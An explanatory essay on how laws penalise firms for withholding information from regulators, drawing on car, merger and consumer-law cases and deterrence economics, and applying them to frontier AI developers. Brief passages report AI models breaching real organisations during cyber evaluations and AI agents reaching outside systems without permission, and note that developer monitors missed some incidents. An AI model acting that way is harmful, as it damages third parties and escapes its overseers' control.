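# Penalties for withholding information from regulators

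## How disclosure duties and their penalties are built

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give information to a public authority. Penalties for withholding information are the fines and other sanctions a firm faces for breaching this duty in any way, from staying silent to giving a misleading answer. Competition authorities, tax offices, customs services and the agencies that oversee cars, chemicals and medicines have used such penalties for decades. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have applied them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

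Most of the argument about these penalties concerns their design. Lawmakers disagree over whether a regulator must first show that withholding the information harmed someone. They also have to decide how large a penalty must be for a firm to prefer disclosure, and whether a law may set it at a single percentage that no official or judge can vary.

### Why regulators depend on firms

Carmakers usually learn of defects before their regulator does because they receive the warranty claims. US law therefore gives manufacturers five working days to file a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to CBS News, which drew on agency documents, Ford found warranty claims about failing rear-view cameras in its 2020 models between February and April 2020, and the matter reached an internal committee in May. NHTSA contacted Ford in July about complaints the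 agency had received. In August Ford showed NHTSA data with high failure rates for many models, and in September it recalled more than 620,000 vehicles in the United States. In November 2024 NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty for the late recall and for inaccurate and incomplete recall information.

Drivers at least gave NHTSA a second source of information. The regulator of an AI developer may have none, especially for models used only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models don't generate the outside signals that a released product does, such as user reports, independent research and press coverage. The US nuclear regulator handles a similar problem by stationing inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. California and New York instead require large frontier developers to submit quarterly summaries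 of the risks from internal use. The states do not receive the underlying test data or raw incident logs, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries.

Tests can also go wrong in ways that only the developer can explain. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. A victim might have noticed the intrusion but would probably have struggled to trace it to a test. The developer had the test set-up and the agent logs, which record what a model does while working on its own. Gomez and colleagues, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*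 (2026), call this position "detection asymmetry", in which developers see the safety problems and also decide whether to escalate them.

### Duties to report and duties to answer

Some disclosure duties are permanent and require a report when a particular event occurs. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Hyundai, which settled a dispute over engine recalls, sets out the American rule for cars. A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of when it "knew or should have known" of it, so ignoring its own warranty data does not delay the deadline. If new information later changes the list of affected vehicles, the firm has five more working days to correct its report. The AI laws that Kwon and Casper compare also set deadlines that start with an event, but the lengths differ. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California's SB 53 allows 15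 days, and both shorten the limit to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* records that financial-sector guidance in South Korea goes further, requiring a report as soon as there is a concern that an incident may occur, without the firm first making its own judgement.

Other duties begin when an authority asks for information. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU, sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules on those models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches, one about safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. EU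 law sometimes treats requests differently depending on how formal they are. For AI systems that the Office supervises directly, a firm may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a false or misleading reply. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the firm can also be penalised for an incomplete reply.

Each type of duty partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A request can obtain detailed information from a firm's files, but the authority has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper give the example of a proposed US federal statute, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. They argue that a company that kept its system unreleased could break that law for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. Under standing duties,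 authorities learn facts they did not know to ask about, usually in less detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured these duties as a way for government to learn of unanticipated risks, and suggested mandatory reporting for model developers alongside voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models. Manufacturers must report defects to NHTSA unprompted, and the agency can also demand answers to specific questions.

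### Four forms of withholding

The simplest way to breach a disclosure duty is not to respond. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, sent the parking company Euro Car Parks an information notice, a formal demand that the recipient must answer. The CMA tried seven times over three months to get a response and received none until it proposed a fine.

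Lateness is harder to judge under a standing duty, because the duty starts when the firm knows of a reportable problem, and the firm may dispute whether or when it knew. Hyundai told NHTSA in June 2015 that it did not consider a fault in its engines a safety matter, since drivers were responding to the knocking noise and the warning lights. It agreed to a recall that September, after the agency raised the danger of cars stalling at speed. NHTSA later asserted that this recall and a second one in 2017 came too late, and Hyundai settled while disputing this.

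A false or incomplete answer can do more damage than silence, since the regulator may believe it. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. That same day, its staff gave the agency a video that showed the dragging, but the company never corrected the report, even in a follow-up ten days after the crash. Authorities often need a second source to catch such an omission. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Procedural Compliance* reports that the Italian competition authority fined Ryanair about $1.47 million for failing to hand over business plans. The airline had said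 it prepared none for Italy or other countries, and the breach came to light after a dawn raid. Ryanair announced an appeal.

Refused access covers obstructing an authority that wants to examine something directly. For an AI developer, this would mean refusing to let officials use a model they intend to evaluate. Older examples come from EU antitrust inspections. The European Commission fined E.ON €38 million in 2008 for a broken seal, and in 2024 fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for the deletion of phone messages during an inspection.

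A single case can involve several of these forms in turn. Euro Car Parks initially did not respond, then sent its first documents 60 days after the deadline.

### The parts of a penalty

A firm is liable for a penalty once it leaves an information notice unanswered, whatever the information would have shown. The CMA had no consumer-law case open against Euro Car Parks when it imposed the fine, and it told the public to assume no wrongdoing. Where a firm has also broken another rule, an authority can penalise the failure to respond separately. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, fined the pornography company 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no age checks and a further £50,000 for leaving an information request unanswered. Some disclosure duties carry no penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counted 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents across twenty jurisdictions,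 and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. In India this is partly deliberate. Its AI governance guidelines separate the national incident database from any threat of penalty so that firms have less reason to withhold reports.

Fault is what the authority must prove about the firm's conduct or state of mind. At the lowest level, the authority need not show any fault, and a missed deadline is enough unless the firm has an excuse. UK consumer law comes close to this. The CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited* records the company's explanation that its officers mistook an early CMA email for a scam, partly because it contained an exclamation mark and ended "many thanks", and blocked the sender. The CMA applied an objective test and rejected the excuse because the emails came from government addresses, copies had arrived by hand and by post, and nobody at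 the company had phoned to check.

Negligence is a more demanding standard, and it is the usual one in EU law. The European Commission's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information* concerns a synthetic turf supplier that answered a formal request incompletely. The Commission had already warned Eurofield that an earlier reply looked incomplete. It found Eurofield at least negligent because the company could have asked what the request covered and chose not to. Criminal charges generally require intent. For example, prosecutors accused Cruise of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation.

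The amount can take several forms:

- A flat sum is a single figure, such as the £20,000 that Ofcom imposed on the message board 4chan for ignoring two information requests.
- A sum per violation multiplies a figure by the number of breaches, so the total depends on whether the law counts reports, days or products.
- A daily penalty grows until the firm complies or the law stops the clock. Greenberg, reporting the 4chan case, gave the daily rate as £100 for at most 60 days, and Ofcom later confirmed that the charge had run to its £6,000 maximum.
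- A percentage applies to a penalty base, most often turnover, which is a firm's total sales revenue in a year before costs.

Authorities can combine a fixed fine with a daily one. In 2025 the Turkish competition authority fined the biotechnology company Novonesis 0.1% of turnover for an incomplete and misleading answer, plus 0.05% for each day the information remained missing. At that rate, the daily fines exceed the initial fine on the third day, and the total reaches 1% of turnover after 18 days.

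The law also determines who imposes the penalty. The CMA used to need a court to compel an answer, as Mondaq's *CMA Imposes £473,000 Penalty For Failure To Comply With Information Notice* explains, but since 2025 it has been able to fine firms itself. Courts still hear appeals. Euro Car Parks has appealed to the High Court and need not pay until the appeal ends, unless the court orders otherwise. American agencies often negotiate penalties. Hyundai's $140 million penalty came from an agreement in which the company accepted the debt but not NHTSA's allegations.

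A negotiated settlement's headline figure can also exceed what the company pays the regulator. Of Hyundai's $140 million, the company had to pay $54 million within 60 days. NHTSA suspended another $46 million and would release it in stages if Hyundai committed no new material violations. Hyundai was to spend the remaining $40 million on its own testing laboratory and safety-data systems.

Penalties can be reduced for several reasons, most commonly cooperation. Eurofield and its former parent company admitted liability and supplied documents that the Commission had not known were missing, and the Commission cut their fine by 30%. Cruise published the findings of its internal investigation, made witnesses available and parted with the employees it held responsible. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if it breaks the terms within three years. In both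 cases, the companies cooperated only after the authorities had begun to investigate them. A self-reporting discount, by contrast, rewards a firm for coming forward before anyone discovers the violation.

### Rates, ceilings and floors

A penalty law can use a percentage as a fixed rate, a ceiling or a floor. A fixed rate applies the same percentage in every case, a ceiling is the most that the authority may impose, and a floor is the least. Suppose that a firm with a turnover of €10 billion answers a request one week late. At a fixed rate of 3%, it owes €300 million, the same as a firm of its size that lied for years. Courts have found some fixed rates disproportionate because of this uniformity. Under a 3% ceiling, the authority can choose any sum up to €300 million and would probably choose a small fraction of that. Under a 3% floor, it must impose at least €300 million.

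Most percentages in disclosure laws set a maximum fine, not a fixed rate. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines "not exceeding" 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million is the maximum, not a minimum, for firms where 3% of turnover would be less than that.

The Euro Car Parks notice shows the arithmetic. UK law caps a one-off penalty for ignoring an information notice at £30,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA took the turnover of the whole corporate group, £63,093,400, so the ceiling was £630,934. It placed the breach in its most serious category and judged the company's conduct reckless, which led it to a starting point of 75% of the ceiling. After rounding, that gave £473,000. (The notice calls this sum a "fixed penalty", meaning a lump sum as opposed to a daily one. It is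 not a fixed-rate penalty.)

A daily penalty is capped at £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is higher. Here 5% of daily turnover was £8,619, so the £15,000 cap applied. At that rate, the daily penalties would have exceeded the lump sum in 32 days, but the CMA dropped them because the company had begun to comply.

Eurofield's fine was much further below its limit. The Commission could have fined it up to 1% of turnover, but chose 0.3% and then applied the 30% discount. The fine of about €172,000 was roughly 0.21% of turnover, a fifth of the maximum.

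### Responses other than fines

An authority can also order a firm to hand over the information or stop using a product, suspend a licence or other permission, or draw an adverse inference, which means deciding the case as if the missing evidence was unfavourable. In serious cases, prosecutors can pursue the company or its managers personally. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of AI Act enforcement. He said an order to stop using a system until the firm can prove compliance may hurt more than a one-off payment.

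## Whether the regulator should have to prove harm

The CMA fined Euro Car Parks without showing that the company's silence had cost anyone money. Firms that face such fines often reply that their omission changed nothing. A legislature could accept that defence by requiring the regulator to prove harm before imposing a penalty, or it could choose one of several weaker requirements.

### Four possible tests

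Suppose that a developer's tests suggest its newest model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The law requires the developer to report such results within a fixed time, and it stays silent. Liability could depend on any of four tests:

- **Actual harm.** The regulator must prove that someone suffered damage and that the withholding caused it. Here it would have to show that an attacker used the model and that a timely report would have prevented the attack.
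- **Potential harm.** The regulator must prove that the withholding created a real risk of damage, even if none followed.
- **Materiality.** The regulator must prove that the missing information could have mattered to a reasonable decision-maker. An official who would have asked for a second round of testing is enough.
- **Breach alone.** The regulator must prove only that the duty applied and that the firm did not meet it.

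Each test is easier to satisfy than the one before it. Potential harm and materiality are the easiest to confuse. Proving potential harm requires evidence about the danger, such as how capable the model really was, while proving materiality requires evidence that the information mattered to a decision. Information can matter to a decision even when nobody is in danger. A law can also combine tests. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have reserved its heaviest civil penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

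Harm can affect the size of a penalty even if it is irrelevant to liability. Attempted murder is a crime even though the victim survives, but courts usually punish murder more heavily. A disclosure law can likewise set a fine for any breach and a larger one for a breach that caused harm.

### Misleading information in EU merger cases

The European Commission reviews large mergers before they take effect, working to tight deadlines and relying heavily on what the companies write in their notification forms. A company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 1% of turnover. Until a reform in 2004 the maximum was €50,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017).

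When Facebook notified its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match user accounts on the two services automatically. Facebook staff knew then that matching was technically possible, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). The false statement had not changed the result, because the Commission's 2014 review included an "even if" assessment that assumed matching was possible and found no competition problem. The Commission still fined Facebook, because the duty to supply correct information applies whether or not the information affects the outcome, but it left the clearance in place. BEUC (2017), the European consumer organisation, welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reopened the merger decision.

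General Electric (GE) made its false statement in January 2017, when it notified the Commission of its purchase of LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. GE stated that it was developing no offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. In fact it was developing and marketing a 12-megawatt turbine, as the Commission learned nine days later when a customer wrote to it unprompted. This mattered because LM was the only independent blade maker, and the Commission had to judge whether GE would gain from denying blades to rival turbine makers. GE withdrew the notification and filed a corrected one, and the Commission cleared the purchase unconditionally in March.

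GE later argued that its error had not affected the review. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) rejects this defence. The Commission reasoned that without the customer's letter, its analysis would have been wrong even though its conclusion would have been the same. It judged the gravity of the breach by how important the information was to the investigation, "regardless of the final outcome". It fined GE €52 million, about 0.05% of the company's turnover.

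In a third case the missing information would have changed the result. Merck, a German chemicals and pharmaceuticals company, bought the American laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich in 2015, and the European Commission approved the deal on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business be sold. Sigma-Aldrich did not mention iCap, a packaging project for the chemicals in that business. According to the Commission's *Case M.8181* (2021), company staff identified the project as relevant in under two hours, and the company then decided on a call not to disclose it. The Commission found that, had it known about iCap, it would have required the project to go to Honeywell, which bought the business. It fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million, or 0.36% of the company's 2014 turnover.

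The Commission counted harm towards the amount of Sigma-Aldrich's fine, listing the effect on the sale among its reasons for treating the breach as grave. Harm did not affect liability, since the Commission repeated that the duty cannot vary with the outcome. The three fines were not consistently higher where the harm was greater. Facebook's false statement did not affect the outcome, yet it paid about half of the maximum, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Sigma-Aldrich paid roughly a third of its maximum and GE about a twentieth. The cases also differed in fault and in the number of breaches, so the effect of harm on the amounts is hard to isolate. Sigma-Aldrich asked for a lower rate than Facebook's and GE's, and the Commission answered that its earlier fines did not bind it.

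### Penalising the act or the harm

In economic terms, the merger fines are act-based sanctions. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement partly by when the authorities step in. An act-based sanction punishes the conduct itself, while a harm-based sanction applies only after damage has occurred. A hotel that operates without the required sprinklers pays an act-based fine whether or not it has a fire.

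Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses a numerical example to show why it matters whether a penalty depends on harm. An act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100 and society would be better off without the act. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the penalty must be at least 500 to deter him, because 10% of 500 is 50. A person with assets of less than 500 will go ahead. If the person is instead certain to face a penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of at least 50 are enough for him to be deterred.

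The gap is wider for withheld information, because the regulator must also prove causation. Suppose one withheld result in ten leads to damage and the regulator can prove the link in half of those cases. A harm-based penalty then falls on only 5% of the firms the regulator catches withholding, so it must be twenty times as large as an act-based penalty to cost them the same on average. Few developers could pay that much if the damage were catastrophic.

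In a simple model where offenders are indifferent to risk, Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that act-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well, but that act-based sanctions punish more people. A regulator that penalises every breach has to process many cases in which the breach caused no harm.

Shavell also makes an argument for harm-based sanctions that seems to fit AI closely. When the state knows less than private parties about how dangerous an act is, it will struggle to set the right penalty, and the harm that follows is useful evidence. His example is someone who leaves a live wire exposed and knows better than the state how likely anyone is to step on it. AI developers likewise know far more about their models than any regulator does.

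The argument for requiring proof of harm is persuasive for penalties on releasing a dangerous model, since officials would have to judge the danger. It is weaker for penalties on withholding, because the regulator needs to know that the developer had a reportable result and did not send it. Shavell observes that safety regulators tend to concentrate on things that are easy to judge and check, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and not on details such as how much wood it keeps in the basement. A missing report is also relatively easy to check. Deciding whether the withheld information was material takes more judgement, so a law that uses this test loses some of that advantage.

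### The argument against requiring proof

The argument against requiring proof of harm is that a disclosure duty protects the regulator's chance to act. An official who receives an alarming result can ask for more tests, warn other developers or order a fix. When the developer withholds the result, the official loses those options, whether or not anyone is later hurt.

One objection to penalising firms without proof of harm is that it allows punishment without a victim. But the law already penalises hotels without sprinklers and drivers who run red lights on empty roads, because these rules are meant to prevent injuries. The objection is stronger against criminal charges than against a moderate fine. It also has some force where the regulator lacks the staff or legal powers to use the reports it receives, since it could have done little with the withheld information.

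The second premise is that nobody can reliably reconstruct the lost chance afterwards. To prove that silence caused an attack, the regulator would have to show that its officials would have understood the report in time, that they would have ordered a remedy, that the developer would have complied, that the remedy would have stopped this attacker, and that the attacker could not have found the same help elsewhere. If each of these five steps is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 33%, so the regulator would fail to show that the silence more likely than not caused the attack. EU judges recognised a similar difficulty in the Omya merger case of 2009, which the European Commission cites in the Sigma-Aldrich decision. The judges held that the need for information must be judged by what the Commission could reasonably have thought when it asked, because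 too many factors affect whether the information will later prove useful for anyone to be certain at that point.

Sometimes, though, the regulator already had the information and so seems to have lost nothing. GE made this defence, citing a call, several drafts and a letter that mentioned its turbine plans. The European Commission found that these had consistently understated how advanced the project was, and it called the customer's intervention coincidental. A firm usually cannot know what a regulator has learned elsewhere, and a tip is less useful without the firm's own data to confirm it. In the Ford case, NHTSA had complaints about the cameras before it saw the company's failure data. The defence is stronger when the firm itself supplied the same facts, clearly and on time, but in the wrong document. EU merger law still treats that as a breach, but a regulator has little reason to impose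 more than a token fine.

The third premise is that concealment destroys the evidence a regulator would need to prove harm. A developer controls its test records and the logs of how people use its models, and it may delete them in the ordinary course of business. If it never reports a result, outsiders never run the follow-up tests that would show how serious the problem was. Firms can also wait until the information loses its value. In December 2015, after Sigma-Aldrich had agreed to sell Honeywell the business that should have included iCap, a Sigma-Aldrich employee emailed colleagues that they might want to make sure "we don't do anything visible on this" for at least six months, noting that Honeywell could ask for additions to the business during that time.

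Most missed deadlines do not destroy any evidence. If the regulator had to prove only a breach, a firm that filed a report on Monday instead of Friday would be liable along with a firm that lied for years. Regulators can deal with trivial breaches through warnings and very small fines, or the law can exclude them with a materiality test. However, firms may use such a test to justify their silence. Sigma-Aldrich maintained that it had decided in good faith not to disclose "a minor packaging project". The Commission replied that a company has no right to decide for itself whether information that officials have expressly requested is necessary. A materiality test therefore works better if the regulator or a court applies it afterwards, by an objective standard, and if the law lists the main events that firms must always report.

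If these premises hold, requiring the regulator to prove harm rewards the firms that are best at concealment. If two developers withhold the same result, the one that keeps fewer records and reveals less to outsiders is less likely to face a claim that can be proved. The requirement would also give firms a reason not to investigate whether their models had hurt anyone.

The remaining objection is that harm is the best measure of how serious a breach was. A court can examine damage as a fact, but the importance of a missing document is partly the regulator's own opinion. Sigma-Aldrich similarly argued that its fine should reflect the project's small commercial value. The US Supreme Court also weighed the slight harm to the government when it struck down the forfeiture of a traveller's undeclared cash in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998).

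This is a good reason to consider harm when setting the fine, but not to make harm a condition of liability. That condition would excuse every firm whose breach was dangerous but happened to do no damage. Proven damage should increase the fine, but the absence of proof should reduce it only a little if the firm controlled the evidence.

### Private claims and government penalties

Private plaintiffs in US federal courts do have to show harm. The Constitution limits these courts to genuine disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, and a breach of a statute is not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a class of 8,185 people sued a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false flags because the bureau had sent their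 reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their files had never left the company.

But missing information can itself be a concrete injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the election regulator to treat the lobbying organisation AIPAC as a political committee, which would have required AIPAC to publish details of its donors and spending. The Court held that the voters could sue because they could not get information that, on their reading of the law, had to be public. The *TransUnion* majority distinguished *Akins* partly because the credit bureau's customers had not shown that any lack of information had affected them.

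Neither case limits what a government agency must prove. In TransUnion the Court stressed that enforcing general compliance with the law is a job for public officials, not private plaintiffs, and it designed its injury rule to keep public enforcement separate from private suits. If a frontier developer hid a test result from a regulator, members of the public probably could not sue over that alone unless the law entitled them to see the result, but the regulator could still impose a fine.

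In June 2026 the Supreme Court considered a case between these two situations, in which a government agency was seeking money on behalf of private victims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had accused Ongkaruck Sripetch and others of a scheme involving the shares of very small companies. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss* explains that the defendants acquired shares, paid for promotions without disclosing their role or their plan to sell, and sold once the price rose. The SEC asked for disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of a violation. Sripetch objected that the agency had not identified any investor who had lost money. One federal appeals court had accepted this argument in an earlier case, and two had rejected it.

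The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Sripetch in *Sripetch v. SEC*, holding that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. Disgorgement is based on the wrongdoer's gain, unlike damages, and a person can profit by violating someone's rights without leaving them poorer. In a 1936 case the Court relied on, described in the National Law Review, a man who ran cave tours had to give a third of his profits to a neighbouring landowner who had suffered no financial harm. According to Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, the test is interference with the victim's legally protected interests.

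The ruling is about profits, so it does not settle what an agency must prove to impose a fine. But it weakens the case for a harm requirement, since it would be odd to demand proof of loss for a fine payable to the state when a remedy meant for victims needs none. Victims' interests still mattered to the Court. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* notes that the Court dismissed worries about purely technical violations because Sripetch had not disputed that he invaded his victims' protected interests. A law that requires reports only to a regulator may create no such private interest, in which case disgorgement could fail where a fine would succeed. Justice Thomas argued separately that SEC disgorgement is now a legal remedy, which would entitle defendants to a jury.

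### Three withheld test results

Suppose that developers A and B each obtain the same alarming cyberattack result and withhold it for six months. Criminals then use A's model in an attack on a hospital, while nobody misuses B's. Developer C withholds a similar result, and later work shows that a faulty test produced it. The four tests lead to different results:

| Test | Developer A (misuse) | Developer B (no misuse) | Developer C (false alarm) |
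|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Liable if the regulator proves causation | Not liable | Not liable |
| Potential harm | Liable | Liable | Liable only if hindsight is excluded |
| Materiality | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Breach alone | Liable | Liable | Liable |

A and B made the same choice with the same knowledge, and differed only in what strangers did with their models. If the regulator had to prove actual harm, B would escape a penalty through luck, and A might escape too if the attackers could have obtained similar help from another model. A penalty meant to influence the decision to report should therefore make both developers liable, ideally for the same basic amount. There is still a case for A to pay more, because the hospital and its patients need compensation and the public will expect a response to the damage. The law can provide for this through a higher fine or a separate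 claim for the attack, without requiring proof of harm for the basic penalty.

Developer C has the best defence of the three, since its report would have sent officials after a problem that did not exist. But C did not know this when the deadline passed. If the law excused false alarms, any developer with an alarming result could stay silent and hope the result was wrong. The developer's own later tests would often be the main evidence of the error. C could have reported on time and explained its doubts, and the regulator could then have checked the test independently.

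Under a strict rule, developers might report every anomaly to protect themselves, and officials could miss the serious ones. A law can limit this by defining how reliable a result must be before the duty begins, for example by requiring reports only of results that persist when the developer repeats the test. Whether C deserves a smaller fine than B depends on how the regulator measures gravity. Under the European Commission's approach in the GE case, the two fines should be similar, because both results were equally important to an official at the time. A regulator that gives weight to consequences would fine C less, though it should first confirm that the alarm was false.

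## How large a penalty must be to make disclosure pay

A regulator that does not have to prove harm can fine more firms, but its fines may still be too small to change what firms do. A fine of €1 million will not persuade a developer to report a test result if it expects to lose €150 million by reporting it. To work out how large a fine must be, economists compare the cost of telling the regulator with the cost of staying silent, allowing for the chance that nobody ever finds out.

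The method goes back to the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of his 1968 article, assumes that people break the law when doing so offers them more, on balance, than other uses of their time and money. The number of offences then depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker had crimes such as burglary and car theft in mind. A burglar may have only a vague idea of either figure, but a company deciding whether to withhold a test result can ask its lawyers to estimate both.

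### The deterrence condition

Let D be the total loss the firm expects from telling the regulator, through fines for the event itself, delay, lost trade and stricter rules. Let p be the probability that the information comes to light even if the firm withholds it. In that case, the firm still loses D and also pays a penalty F for withholding the information.

A firm that discloses loses D for certain. A firm that stays silent loses D + F with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so silence costs it p(D + F) on average. Disclosure is no more expensive than silence when

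D ≤ p(D + F).

Subtracting pD from both sides gives D(1 − p) ≤ pF, and dividing by p gives the smallest penalty that works:

F ≥ D(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds against detection. If the firm has a one-in-five chance of being found out, the odds against are four to one, and the penalty must be at least four times D. The same formula shows which secrets a given penalty can bring out. At p = 0.2, a flat €1 million makes disclosure worthwhile only if disclosure costs €250,000 or less, and a €600 million penalty works up to €150 million. These limits shrink quickly as detection becomes less likely:

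| Detection probability | Smallest penalty that works | Limit on D with a €1 million penalty | Limit on D with a €600 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × D | €1 million | €600 million |
| 20% | 4 × D | €250,000 | €150 million |
| 10% | 9 × D | €111,000 | €67 million |
| 5% | 19 × D | €53,000 | €32 million |

The formula assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a firm caught later loses as much as it would have lost by reporting on time. If silence lets a developer release a model six months earlier, the developer keeps those six months of sales even if it is caught later. In the extreme case, where discovery costs the firm nothing except the penalty, F must be D/p, or five times D at p = 0.2.

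Economists usually base fines on harm rather than on the offender's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, divide the harm by the probability of detection, so an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection should carry a fine of $4,000. They use harm because they want people to go ahead with acts whose benefits exceed it. A penalty for withholding information need not depend on harm, so the expected penalty only has to exceed what the firm gains by silence.

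*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a study of language models that submit their reasoning for audit, derives almost the same condition but also accounts for the effort of preparing a report. Its formulas imply that a smaller penalty is enough if a convincing false report takes more work than an honest one. (The paper's inequality gives the effort term the opposite sign, which does not follow from the preceding formulas.) Record-keeping rules could therefore reduce the penalty needed, since a developer with detailed test logs would have to falsify more records to support a lie.

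### Why a percentage of turnover misses the worst secrets

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fixed penalty of 3%, or €600 million, for withholding any information. It is late with paperwork that would cost €100,000 to hand over. At p = 0.2, a penalty of €400,000 would be enough to make it comply, and the actual penalty is 1,500 times that. The same developer also has a test result that would delay its main product for half a year, at a cost of €2 billion. The penalty would have to be €8 billion to make it disclose this result. Withholding the result costs the developer €520 million on average, almost €1.5 billion less than disclosing it.

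The mismatch arises because turnover measures the size of the firm, while D depends on what the firm is hiding. D tends to rise with the danger, since a more alarming result brings longer delays and stricter conditions. A fixed percentage of turnover is therefore larger relative to D for trivial breaches than for serious ones. Under a penalty ceiling, officials could fine the late paperwork lightly, but they still could not fine the firm more than €600 million for withholding the test result.

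The most serious results may be harder to hide. If a withheld result concerns a weakness that attackers are likely to exploit in public, p could be much higher than 0.2. But if disclosure costs €2 billion and the penalty is €600 million, p would have to reach about 0.77 before the developer preferred to report.

A large maximum fine works better if obeying the law is fairly cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to India's data-protection law, with illustrative figures. A firm that neglects its safeguards saves 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), but risks a fine of 250 crore and a loss of reputation worth 100 crore. Complying is better for the firm if the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That is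 reasonable when the fine is 25 times the cost of compliance, but it does not apply to the developer above, whose fine is less than a third of its cost of disclosure. The loss of reputation does apply, and a regulator can count it towards F if customers would punish concealment more than they would punish the bad news itself.

### Larger fines or better detection

Nobody knows p for frontier AI, and it may be low. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviewed this year's incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems without permission, and found that the known cases are an undercount. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. The companies overlooked these events rather than hiding them, so the figures do not measure p directly, but they suggest that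 an inspector relying on a developer's logs would miss a good deal. Outsiders can sometimes find what companies miss. The research laboratory Transluce used public traces to show that agent activity had begun by March, two months earlier than previously known, but a test result that never leaves the company leaves no such traces.

As a rough comparison, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever discovered. If withheld information were discovered at the same rate, the penalty for withholding it would have to be twice D.

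In the deterrence condition, doubling p has a larger effect than doubling F. A €600 million penalty at p = 0.2 deters firms from concealing secrets that would cost them up to €150 million to disclose. Doubling the penalty raises this limit to €300 million, while doubling p raises it to €400 million, because a firm that is caught loses D as well as paying the penalty.

But raising a fine is much cheaper for the state than improving detection. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 lets the authority cut the detection probability from 25% to 10%. The expected fine is still $1,000, and the authority spends less on inspectors. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to set the fine as high as possible and keep detection low. Becker thought this explained a political habit of spending little on police and imposing harsh sentences.

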